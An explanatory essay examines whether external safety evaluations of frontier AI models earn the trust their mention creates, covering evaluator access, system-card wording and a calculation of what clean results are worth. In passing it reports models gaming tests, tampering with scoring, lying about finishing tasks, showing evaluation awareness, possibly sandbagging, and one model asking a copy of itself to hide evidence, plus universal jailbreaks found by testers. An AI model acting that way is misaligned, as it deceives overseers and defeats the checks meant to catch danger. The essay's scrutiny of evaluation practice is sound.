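# Whether outside safety work gives frontier AI releases credit they have not earned

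## What is outside safety work on frontier AI models?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models and are usually called frontier developers. Before releasing a model, a developer tests, for instance, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a corporate network. The developer also publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Outside safety work is what people outside the company contribute to this process. Outside evaluators, who may work for private groups or government institutes, test the model, attack its safeguards, do research with the developer's staff, or check the developer's arguments about risk.

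Developers cite this work when they release a model. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the model is much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards). It bases this claim on some offline tests and a "program of rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation". The word "external" will probably make most readers trust the claim a little more. That is part of its purpose, since OpenAI explains elsewhere that being open about outside assessments "builds trust". How much more readers should trust the claim depends on what the outsiders did and on what terms.

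### Who does the work

METR is a research nonprofit best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research studies scheming, which is when AI models covertly work against their developers towards goals that nobody intended. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that investigates how models behave and builds open tools for others to do the same. Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability, the attempt to explain what a model does from its internal workings.

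Two of the six main evaluators belong to governments. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name in February 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, is its American counterpart. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, reports that CAISI tests cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and the safeguards around them. Other evaluators specialize in narrower areas, such as SecureBio in biological risk and Irregular in hacking.

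### Five kinds of work

Capability testing before release measures what a model can do, whether or not the developer means to allow it. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes methods that range from cheap to expensive: question sets that another model marks automatically, tasks in which the model acts as an agent with tools, sessions in which experts probe it by hand, and studies that compare people who have the model's help with people who have only a tool such as a search engine. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026, the institute ran the model as an agent through a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that it completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts, against 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The institute concluded that the model could attack at least small company networks with weak defences,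 once somebody had given it access and directed it to attack. It also warned that the simulated networks were simpler and smaller than real ones.

In attempts to break safeguards, testers assume the model has the dangerous ability and try to get at it as a hostile user would. For the same release, OpenAI gave UK AISI access that real attackers lack, including the reasoning of the monitor that screens the model's answers and the exact wording of the policy behind it. In every round, often within hours, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks, meaning jailbreaks that work across many forbidden requests without a redesign for each. OpenAI then worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks it had heard about, but UK AISI expects more testing to turn up similar ones. OpenAI disclosed both that the work had improved the product and that the safeguards could still be broken.

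In joint research, the outside group and the developer's staff study a method or phenomenon together, and any bearing on a particular release is indirect. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists several such projects with OpenAI. In one, the two organisations stress-tested training techniques that OpenAI had designed to prevent scheming. The developer can use such results to decide whether a technique deserves further use. They do not assess the next model it releases, although a company can easily mention the partnership and the model on the same page.

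In a risk report, a developer argues that the risk from its models is acceptable. An outside reviewer examines that argument more than the models themselves, checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR went further in its pilot Frontier Risk Report and wrote the assessment itself. METR's *Why donate?* says the project covered the danger of "rogue deployment", roughly AI agents running inside a developer beyond the staff's control, and that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR sent the companies a questionnaire, so it still relied a good deal on what they told it.

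In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the AI company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December 2026, in which Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal evaluations catch deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. The case for embedding evaluators is that testing a finished model reveals only part of the risk. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Some of the worst failures could happen much earlier, while the company is using the model internally, and may depend on whether the company monitors every place the model runs.

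### From first access to the system card

GPT-5.6 Sol is a good release to follow through the whole process, because METR and OpenAI each published an account of the same evaluation.

OpenAI decided what METR could use. METR (2026) lists the final model, a "railfree" version of it, the model's raw chain of thought (the working text it produces before an answer), a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software, and updated answers to the key claims in the risk questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement. It does not say when its access began, but OpenAI says that four private teams that attacked the safeguards had access from 3 June.

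METR chose the test. It used its Time Horizon suite, a set of software tasks for which METR knows roughly how long a skilled person needs. The headline number is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol the number fell apart, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate then turned on what METR did with such runs:

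| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | beyond 270 hours | outside the suite's reliable range |

METR declined to treat any of the three as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. METR made this judgement itself, but based it on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

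OpenAI's communications and legal staff then had to approve METR's post before publication. METR describes an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and says it did not change any conclusion, takeaway or tone as a result of the review. It adds that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so readers should not take the evaluation for "robust formal oversight or accountability". METR published the post on 26 June. R&D World reported that OpenAI opened the model to a group of "trusted partners" the same day.

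OpenAI wrote the paragraph in the system card, dated 9 July, and labels it as the company's own summary, with a link to METR's full report. The summary is fair on the main points. OpenAI reports that the cheating rate was unusually high, that METR did not trust the number, and that METR still judged the model incapable of fully automating AI research. OpenAI adds its own explanation, that the cheating may come from training the model to be persistent. It leaves out the three estimates, the non-disclosure agreement, its own right of approval and METR's caution about oversight. It also leaves out some praise, since METR had called it a reassuring sign that OpenAI caught the model's misbehaviour and shared the incidents. A reader who stops at the system card therefore learns the finding but not the terms on which METR produced it.

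OpenAI also made the decision to release. It describes an internal report on the safeguards, followed by a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group, after which the company determined that the safeguards were good enough for general availability. The outsiders' findings could inform these steps, but OpenAI does not describe any outside evaluator as having a vote.

### Tests, audits and certificates

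Most of the work above is less thorough than the word "audit" implies, although people often call the organisations in this field auditors, as Krywko does in the *Scientific American* article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

A test records how a model performed on a particular task with a particular setup, such as succeeding 7 times out of 10. An audit checks someone else's claim against a standard, and the party being audited does not control what the auditor may see or report. For instance, OpenAI claims in the GPT-5.6 system card that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. To audit that claim, an outsider would need an agreed meaning for "sufficiently", the full internal report that the card only summarizes, and the freedom to publish a negative finding. METR's evaluation of the same model was not an audit, because OpenAI chose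 the access and could have blocked some of the conclusions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes something closer to an audit, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, modeled on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries.

A certificate goes further still, because its issuer vouches for the whole system so that other people can rely on it without examining the evidence themselves. In its early lessons, UK AISI said it thought the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify that a particular system is safe. It said evaluations could offer a snapshot of a system's capabilities and weaknesses, an independent check on companies' claims, and an incentive for companies to try harder.

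The main reason is that a model may fail a test either because the task is beyond it or because the testers used the wrong prompt or tools. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and the institute wrote that it was still a long way from being able to claim that it could elicit as much as a determined attacker might. Testers also cannot directly test some of the things that matter most, such as the capacity for mass harm, because the test itself would be dangerous. They use substitutes, and then have to show that the substitutes are good ones.

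Short testing periods also limit the evidence. The institute sorted its work into tiers. The lightest was a set of automated tests that took a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, and the institute rated their accuracy as low. The deepest tier, with full expert probing and perhaps studies of human users, took several weeks. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a tally by miclchen drawn largely from system cards, reports that the institute had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Under the old schedule, that is about enough time to run the automated tests but not to check and write up the results, though the institute may well have become faster since.

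The document containing the institute's statement about certification mentions the Seoul summit of May 2024 and predates the institute's change of name in February 2025, so it was written between the two. The institute has kept the text on its website under a note about the new name. Its later findings are similarly cautious, and read as test results rather than certification. In the results that OpenAI summarised in July 2026, the institute offered "initial evidence" that GPT-5.6 Sol has no strong tendency to sabotage safety research. It asked for caution because it had covered few scenarios and because the model sometimes showed awareness of being tested (in 3.2 per cent of one evaluation and 9 per cent of another). These findings do not restate the institute's position on certification, and its remark about a young science carries somewhat less weight after two years. Still, *This is how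 evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR (Huo, 2026), found that questions "abound" about the state of the field's methods and about its independence.

### Safety-washing and unearned legitimacy

Safety-washing means presenting an activity as evidence of safety when it provides little or no such evidence. The word is modeled on "greenwashing", the same charge made about companies' environmental claims. Audit-washing is a narrower term for using a weak or limited audit to give false assurance about a system. Little of the current outside safety work is an audit, so the term fits best when a developer or journalist lets a test be taken for an audit.

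Unearned legitimacy is the difference between the confidence that readers draw from outside involvement and the confidence that the resulting evidence supports. The term is more useful here than words that suggest a culprit, because it doesn't assume a motive. The gap can exist even when every sentence in a system card is true and the evaluator has been careful to state its limits, if readers take "METR evaluated the model" to mean "METR found the model safe". It can also be zero, or negative when good outside work gets less credit than it deserves.

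Some researchers use "safetywashing", usually as one word, for a different complaint. They object to benchmarks that developers and academics present as measures of safety but whose scores mostly rise with a model's general capability. A developer can then report an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, without any outside evaluator.

Critics argue that much outside safety work is too shallow, or too controlled by the developer, to justify the trust it creates when a model is released. Others reply that outsiders find and publish things that would otherwise stay hidden, even when their scrutiny is flawed.

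## How could outside work give a release credit it has not earned?

The argument that a release can get more credit from outside work than it deserves has five premises:

1. The outside work has limits. The evaluator had only a few days, say, or tested for one danger out of several.
2. The developer presents the work as independent scrutiny of the release.
3. Readers cannot see the limits, or could see them and overlook them.
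4. Readers then trust the release more than the evidence warrants.
5. The extra trust changes what users, investors or lawmakers do.

The argument fails if any one of its premises is false. For example, a release gets no unearned credit from a weak test if the developer describes the test as weak, or from an exaggerated claim if nobody believes it.

Few people dispute the premise that outside work has limits, since the evaluators point them out themselves. Even a thorough test before release comes too late to prevent harm during internal use. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (METR, 2025) contrasts AI models with cars and toys, where the main risk is to the customer. The other premises concern wording, belief and behaviour, listed here from most to least evidence.

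### Who makes the argument

The bluntest version of this criticism comes from an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, the adviser argues that METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI convey "a false sense of independence" from the companies they test. Developers decide who gets access and on what terms, while METR and Apollo Research list developers as partners on their home pages. The adviser imagines the evaluators' resulting attitude as "we de facto help with their PR".

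The adviser says that evaluators' silence about human extinction can also create credit, independently of system cards. Evaluators rarely mention extinction in public, and in the adviser's experience people take this silence as neutral confirmation that the situation isn't urgent. A web search supports the claim that evaluators rarely mention it (no results for "extinction" on UK AISI's website, two on METR's and one on Apollo Research's). The only evidence for how people interpret the silence is the adviser's experience. One commenter replied that the essay overstates its case but makes important points that people discuss too little. Another objected to inferring harm from people's past employers, and thought the evaluators' fear of losing access was a much better criticism.

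A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs*, discusses how a developer can control what outsiders may examine and how the public hears about the results. The author speculates that the heads of the leading labs each believe their own path to superintelligence is the safest, which would give them a reason to disclose as little as possible while appearing open. The author would therefore give credit only for actions that are hard to explain without good faith, such as giving up the right to approve evaluators' publications. The author puts the chance that any frontier lab does this within a year at 10 per cent.

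Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was new, is more about politics than motives. Leicht wants evaluations to become a basis for AI policy, and thinks the way people fund, report and use them is making that harder. Some evaluators share funders with the policy groups that lobby for mandatory evaluations, which gives opponents an easy line of attack. Evaluators and developers also both gain from alarming results about what a model can do, because the evaluator gets attention and the developer's product sounds powerful. Leicht thinks a model that misbehaves in 1 per cent of cases makes almost as good a headline as one that misbehaves in 50 per cent. Developers can amplify such findings through the access they grant and the results they feature in a system card. A company can therefore get credit for its model's capability from a test that seems to criticise it.

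Leicht also describes a "rabbit-duck problem", in which two readers can draw opposite lessons from one result. If a model schemes in a test, a worried reader concludes that it can scheme, while a sceptic concludes that somebody prompted it to. This complicates the argument above, because the same outside finding may raise one reader's trust in a release and lower another's.

Leicht argues that inaction is being normalised. Developers publish troubling results and release the model anyway, and everybody gets used to it. On this account, a release looks responsible because testing took place, whatever the testers found. In Leicht's view, if the results show serious present danger, the evaluators should be calling loudly for a halt. If they only show where the technology is heading, as Leicht believes, the dramatic presentation is overblown and will damage the evaluators' credibility later.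 Sceptics could argue that evaluators worried about o1 too, that OpenAI released it, and that nothing happened. Leicht wants evaluations to lead to a recommendation, anywhere from no release to release without limits, and to a statement of whether the finding concerns the current model or future ones.

In *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, Samadi (2026) examines the wording of system cards. Samadi accepts that a card has to summarize, since no public document can reproduce the whole internal record. The summary is acceptable if a reader can still tell what the evaluators tested, what they compared it with, which threshold applied, whether safeguards were on, how hard the simulated attackers tried, and what uncertainty remained. Without those details, Samadi writes, evaluation functions "less as evidence than as assurance".

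Samadi's main example is the "Medium" persuasion score in OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o. OpenAI rated the voice version low risk, and the text version only "marginally" crossed into medium. The model's articles and chatbots were not more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, though they did better in 3 of 12 instances. Its audio clips shifted opinion 78 per cent as much as human recordings did, and its conversations 65 per cent as much as human conversations. A week later the measured effects were close to zero. Samadi considers this relatively strong reporting, because OpenAI printed the details under the label. The label probably makes GPT-4o sound more worrying than the results do, so reducing results to one label can also give a release less credit than it has earned.

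Another of Samadi's examples shows how one accurate number could mislead readers. Anthropic used an attack tool from Gray Swan, an outside company, to test whether hidden instructions could hijack Claude Sonnet 4.6 while it was coding. With extended thinking on, the attacks never succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with both extended thinking and safeguards on, a single attempt succeeded 8 per cent of the time. Given 200 attempts at the same goal, at least one succeeded 50 per cent of the time, compared with 42.9 per cent without safeguards. Anthropic published the full tables, but a company could accurately report only the coding result and leave readers with the wrong idea about the model as a whole.

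More generally, it matters whether safeguards are on during a test, because they make it a test of the product rather than of the model alone. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that testing only with safeguards or only without them can mislead, and found that companies rarely do both.

### What a clean result is worth

A simple calculation shows how large the gap between confidence and evidence can get. Suppose that, before any testing, a model has a 10 per cent chance of some dangerous property. An evaluator runs a test that never raises a false alarm, and that detects the property with probability *s* if the model has it. A clean result then has two possible explanations. The model may be harmless, which has probability 0.9, or it may be dangerous and the test missed it, which has probability 0.1(1 − *s*). The chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous is therefore

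0.1(1 − *s*) / (1 − 0.1*s*)

| Chance that the test detects the danger (*s*) | Chance of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 8.2% |
| 0.4 | 6.3% |
| 0.8 | 2.2% |
| 0.95 | 0.6% |

A reader who assumes that *s* is 0.8 when it is really 0.2 believes the risk is 2.2 per cent when it is 8.2 per cent, nearly four times as high. A reader can also make the opposite mistake, dismissing a good test as theatre and putting the risk at 8.2 per cent when it has fallen to 2.2 per cent.

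Publication matters as much as the test. If half of all adverse results stay unpublished, a test with an *s* of 0.8 produces a public warning for only 40 per cent of dangerous models. A reader who hears nothing bad should put the risk at 6.3 per cent. This assumes that silence is ambiguous, for instance because developers don't announce every evaluation. If they published every clean result, readers could infer from silence that a result was bad.

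The other assumptions matter less than one might expect. If the starting chance of danger is 1 per cent instead of 10, the error shrinks to 0.6 of a percentage point, but the true risk is still about four times the assumed one. If the starting chance stays at 10 per cent but the test wrongly flags a tenth of harmless models, the assumed risk becomes 2.4 per cent and the true risk 9.0 per cent. The calculation also treats danger as yes-or-no and assumes that adverse results go unpublished at random. If the worst results are the most likely to stay private, a lack of published adverse results is even less reassuring about the worst dangers.

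Developers often name several evaluators in one system card, and the calculation applies there too. Five tests for the same danger, each with an *s* of 0.2, would together cut the risk to about 3.5 per cent if they failed independently, but only to 8.2 per cent if they all missed the same things. And if one group tests for biological danger and another for hacking, a clean result on biological danger is very little evidence about hacking.

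Evaluators seldom put a number on *s*, and several things can lower it without changing the reported result. One is the token budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a simulated cyberattack in which UK AISI let models use 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes) instead of 10 million. Performance rose by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the 100 million limit. A tester who had stopped at 10 million could have missed an ability that a patient attacker would find. Another is the method of attack. Samadi discusses a report in which Google DeepMind found that many defences that do well against a fixed set of attacks fail once the attacker adapts to them.

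The model can also lower *s* by behaving differently when it notices a test. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research cited strong evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6. Good behaviour in such a test is weak evidence, so a reader's estimate should barely change. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that OpenAI's success in catching the model's misbehaviour was reassuring, but that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. METR added that traditional testing before release cannot settle the matter.

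### What the developers say the testing is for

The developers are open about wanting outside testing to create trust. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the testing is meant to validate safety claims, protect against blind spots, increase transparency and "foster trust in the depth of our capability evaluations and safeguards". This is a reasonable aim, since a company that passes a rigorous test should get credit for it. But if trust is one of the goals, readers need to know what kind of outside work was done.

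The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, describes three functions of outside assessment in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's own tests and reasoning by re-running experiments or reviewing the methods and the argument. In robustness work, they test the developer's claims with their own methods or attack the safeguards. In supplementation, they lend the developer expertise or staff it lacks. The Forum says supplementation is "less about evaluating claims related to the safety of a model".

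So a biologist who helps a developer design a better internal test has done something valuable but has not checked the developer's conclusion. The developer can truthfully call this work "external" in a system card, the same word it would use for a hostile test by a government institute. The Frontier Model Forum does say that outside assessment can complement a developer's internal safety work but cannot replace it. It also lists mistakes that reviewers should look for in a developer's reasoning, including treating absent evidence as evidence of absence, which in the calculation above means assuming a high *s*.

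In one case OpenAI describes, readers could see what the outside work had changed. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous it could become if somebody retrained it for harm. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat such large experiments, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to examine its methods and results over several weeks. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

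In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI says outside evaluators should report what claim their test supports, which version of the system they tested, with what budget and safeguards, and how they checked for distortions such as cheating, refusals and evaluation awareness. If performance was still improving when the budget ran out, they should call the result a lower bound. These rules are also a good standard for how developers describe the evaluators' work.

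### Developers' wording beside evaluators' caveats

The fairest passage is in the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, where OpenAI discloses a gap in the testing of its own product that it could easily have left out. OpenAI reports that UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to build a universal jailbreak, which drew forbidden answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the version it gave UK AISI had a configuration problem, so UK AISI "was unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration".

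OpenAI included other evaluators' caveats and unfavourable results in the same card. SecureBio had not systematically tested whether jailbreaks could defeat the biological safeguards, and was unsure whether the safeguards would hold against a highly motivated user. The versions it tested also differed slightly from the one OpenAI released. Apollo Research found that the model never deliberately underperformed on one set of tests designed to tempt it to do so. In a related test, though, 52 per cent of the samples where the model had a reason to underperform showed at least moderate signs that it knew about the evaluation. Apollo also found that the model lied about having completed an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of samples, against 7 per cent for GPT-5.4.

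A reader gets a different impression from the web summary of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), where the company says it is releasing the model with "our strongest set of safeguards to date". That may well be true, since it only compares the safeguards with OpenAI's earlier ones. It could be true even though UK AISI broke an earlier version of the new safeguards in six hours and never confirmed the repair. The passage about UK AISI is on page 42 of the full document. Directly below it, OpenAI reports that the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak found in separate external campaigns, in which experts played the attacker. This is good evidence about those particular jailbreaks, but a hurried reader could easily think it also shows that the repair worked, which UK AISI was unable to confirm.

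The introduction to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card, from July, is a poor example because it describes the effort put into safeguard testing but not the outcome. Its list of the "six most important things to know" includes that this testing was more intensive than for any earlier release. External testers used "a diverse set of approaches to find gaps", automated searches for universal jailbreaks took over 700,000 GPU hours, and OpenAI reproduces, mitigates and retests reported jailbreaks "so that gaps are addressed". The card reports only much later that UK AISI broke the cyber safeguards in every round. The introduction has room for that result, even if it can't include every detail that OpenAI's playbook asks for. OpenAI is more candid elsewhere in the list, where it says that GPT-5.6 shows a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended.

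Anthropic's summaries raise a different problem. Anthropic rates the risk from automated AI research as low in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, because it judges that the model is well below the level of its human researchers and speeds up their work only in line with current trends. It adds that METR's external testing "produced findings consistent with this assessment". Anthropic used almost the same sentence about Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026.

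The phrase "consistent with" can sound stronger than it is. If a test has an *s* of 0.2, 80 per cent of dangerous models will produce a result consistent with safety. OpenAI could truthfully have written the same sentence about METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though METR's main measurement had failed and its agreement rested on other evidence. The sentence in Anthropic's summary may reflect much better evidence, but readers can't tell from the sentence alone. METR's agreement doesn't cover other risks, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it does. In the same summary, Anthropic raises its own estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, citing recent incidents.

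Evaluators can make this kind of credit easier to judge. In its review of Anthropic's earlier pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR (2025) listed the unredacted material Anthropic had supplied, including the full report and an internal review of it. METR also tried to mark the conclusions that relied on non-public evidence. But evaluators can make their own caveats easy to miss. METR disclosed OpenAI's right of approval at the top of the GPT-5.6 Sol report, but put its warning against treating the work as formal oversight in a footnote.

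These examples support a narrower premise than the critics' strongest language suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic often report outside findings in detail, including some that reflect badly on them. But the summaries of their cards tend to leave out the caveats given in the body and to mention "external testing" without stating the result, which the reader has to look up.

### Do readers miss the limits?

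Outside safety work can lead some readers to give a release less credit, as it did with the journalist Shakeel Hashim. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, he led a newsletter with UK AISI's unfinished check. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), he wrote that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He allowed that the safeguards might be robust, but thought outside testing was of limited use if the testers could not verify safety and the company had no obligation to listen to them.

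The trade press also reported METR's doubts about GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* put the main caveat in the headline, gave all three of METR's estimates, and explained that the evaluation did not show the model could reliably do 270 hours of human work. Specialists have also started to review the documents themselves. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a comparison of that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, to see how transparent and verifiable they are.

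Most customers and legislators, unlike journalists and specialists, do not read these documents for a living. An experiment could directly test what ordinary readers conclude. One group would read about a release with no mention of an outside evaluator, a second would read a version that names one, and a third would read that version with the caveats included. Each group would then estimate the risk. The people who make the argument rely on other kinds of evidence. Leicht reasons from incentives, Samadi from the wording of documents, and the ControlAI adviser from personal experience. Their case makes it plausible that readers overlook limits, but it does not show how many do or how much their trust changes.

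There is better support for the other half of the premise, that readers *cannot* see some of the limits. For example, OpenAI reports that CAISI worked with other parts of the US government to test GPT-5.5's biological capabilities on hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security, and found no broad increase in capability compared with a version of GPT-5 that does not refuse requests. OpenAI gives no scores or tasks. There may be excellent reasons to keep those secret, but a reader has almost nothing from which to estimate *s*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that transparency alone cannot produce well-calibrated trust in frontier AI because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential. If so, part of the gap would remain even with an honest system card and a careful reader.

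Readers may also credit the model when they should credit the company. *Beware safety-washing* includes in its definition of the term the false impression that safety is a big priority for a company, which is different from the belief that a product is safe. Inviting METR or UK AISI to test a model is some evidence that a company takes safety seriously, particularly if the company then publishes bad results. It is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, but a reader could easily go from the first belief to the second without noticing.

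### From belief to action

A mistaken belief about risk changes a decision only if it moves the estimated risk from one side of the decision-maker's limit to the other. Suppose a hospital will use a model if the chance of the dangerous property is below 5 per cent. It goes ahead because it takes a clean result to mean 2.2 per cent, but it would refuse if it knew the true figure was 8.2 per cent. The same error wouldn't affect a buyer with a limit of 1 per cent, who would refuse at either figure, or one with a limit of 10 per cent, who would use the model even without the test. The buyers whose decisions the error changes are also the ones with most reason to look at outside tests.

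There is reason to think such decision-makers exist. According to the summary of *Frontier AI Auditing*, weak outside scrutiny inhibits the confident use of AI in high-stakes settings, which implies that some organisations would use it more if somebody they trusted vouched for it. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, governments and evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control, including when governments buy models for high-stakes work. Apollo does this kind of evaluation and would gain from deeper access, but its point about procurement is reasonable. A government that buys a model partly because outsiders tested it is relying on *s*, even if nobody has estimated it.

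The critics don't cite a documented case in which an outside evaluator's name decided a purchase, investment or vote. It is also unclear whether outside evaluations make lawmakers more or less likely to regulate. The ControlAI adviser believes that evaluations draw effort away from regulation, but Hashim, writing in Transformer, used UK AISI's unfinished check of GPT-5.5 to argue that no developer should decide whether its own model is safe to release.

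## How much have outside evaluators been allowed to see?

The value of a clean test result depends on the test's chance of catching a real danger (*s* in the calculation above). Developers largely determine that chance when they decide how long evaluators get, which versions of the model they can use, and whether they can read its reasoning or examine its internals. Between 2023 and mid-2026, the best arrangements expanded to give evaluators access to much more of the model but not much more time, and some of the shortest test periods are recent.

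### The position in 2023 and 2024

METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and an early Claude model and published its findings in March 2023. In the dated list in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, the next evaluation with a developer is of GPT-4o, in August 2024, almost 17 months later. METR apparently had no standing access to unreleased models in the meantime, though many people in AI safety believed it did.

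The public record from the spring of 2024 is dated but useful as a baseline. It contained one recent case of a frontier developer giving a model to METR, Apollo Research or UK AISI before release. Google DeepMind had apparently shared Gemini 1.0 Ultra with UK AISI, but left the safety training and filters in place and did not allow fine-tuning (further training on the evaluator's own examples). Google published no results. Developers also brought in outside experts to probe models by hand, but this was much lighter work. An expert might spend about 10 hours on it, while an evaluator would bring standard tests that had taken something like 10,000 hours to build.

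Google gave outside groups more access to Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had a February 2024 version for "a number of weeks", designed their own tests, and could turn the safety filters down or off. Some worked full time, but others worked one to three days a week and may have had only a few working days in total.

### Five evaluations compared

The table below compares that arrangement with four later ones. Dashes mark details missing from the accounts in OpenAI's and METR's publications and in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

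| Model and evaluator | Time allowed | Versions | Safeguards off? | Reasoning visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, several groups (early 2024) | "a number of weeks" | one, from February 2024 | filters only | no separate reasoning to see |
| o3, METR (April 2025) | 15 days | earlier checkpoints | – | apparently not |
| GPT-5, METR (August 2025) | 3 weeks | the "thinking" version | – | in some tests |
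| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apollo Research and UK AISI (September 2025) | a week at most | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (June 2026) | – | final and "railfree" | probably, in the "railfree" version | yes |

METR tested earlier checkpoints of o3, which are copies of the model saved during training, and OpenAI shared some internal results to help METR interpret its findings. METR caught the model cheating in roughly 1 per cent of attempts. In an exercise about speeding up a calculation, the model successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. This raised the possibility of sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do. METR saw no sign of deliberate sandbagging in o3's outputs, but sandbagging would not necessarily show up there. METR concluded that testing a fully trained model supports only limited assurances about safety.

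METR could read GPT-5's reasoning in some tests. According to OpenAI, METR had another model check the reasoning from 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. People who read some of it found that GPT-5 sometimes recognized that it was being tested, and in one run it named the exact exercise. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, such as whether it had trained the model in a way that would teach it to hide its reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says these answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. METR's head, Beth Barnes, told Transformer that increased access and better methods had allowed "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models". METR still thought a sufficiently capable model could have undermined the tests, though it considered this well beyond the models of the time.

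The checklist gave METR more information but no way to verify it. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it used a similar list and wrote that it had "not independently verified these statements". It also did not assess sabotage inside the company, partly because a convincing answer might require much deeper collaboration with OpenAI.

By the time of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version of the model that presumably lacked the usual safeguards. It still focused on the model's capabilities rather than its alignment. To learn how the model had misbehaved inside OpenAI, METR relied on incidents the company chose to share, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR wrote that only deep access to OpenAI's internal systems could show whether later models had improved or had just learned to evade detection.

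### How limits on access hide danger

Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with less than about three weeks can usually find only the obvious problems. They rarely have time to design new tests, build tools that suit the model, or repeat a test that failed for a routine technical reason. In February 2025, METR had only a week with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 before the model's release.

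When evaluators can test a model only with its safeguards on, they may not be able to tell whether it could have done a task it refused. OpenAI gave SecureBio both the ordinary GPT-5 and a "helpful-only" version, which isn't trained to refuse harmful requests. The ordinary model refused every prompt in SecureBio's longer biological tests, but the helpful-only version scored 0.975 out of 1 on one of them, a design task. With only the ordinary model, an evaluator would have learned almost nothing from those tests about what someone could get from it after a successful jailbreak.

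Evaluators can also overestimate a risk if they test only a version that customers don't use. Apollo Research found that the helpful-only GPT-5 acted deceptively in 28 per cent of runs in tests built to provoke deception, compared with about 4 per cent for the ordinary version.

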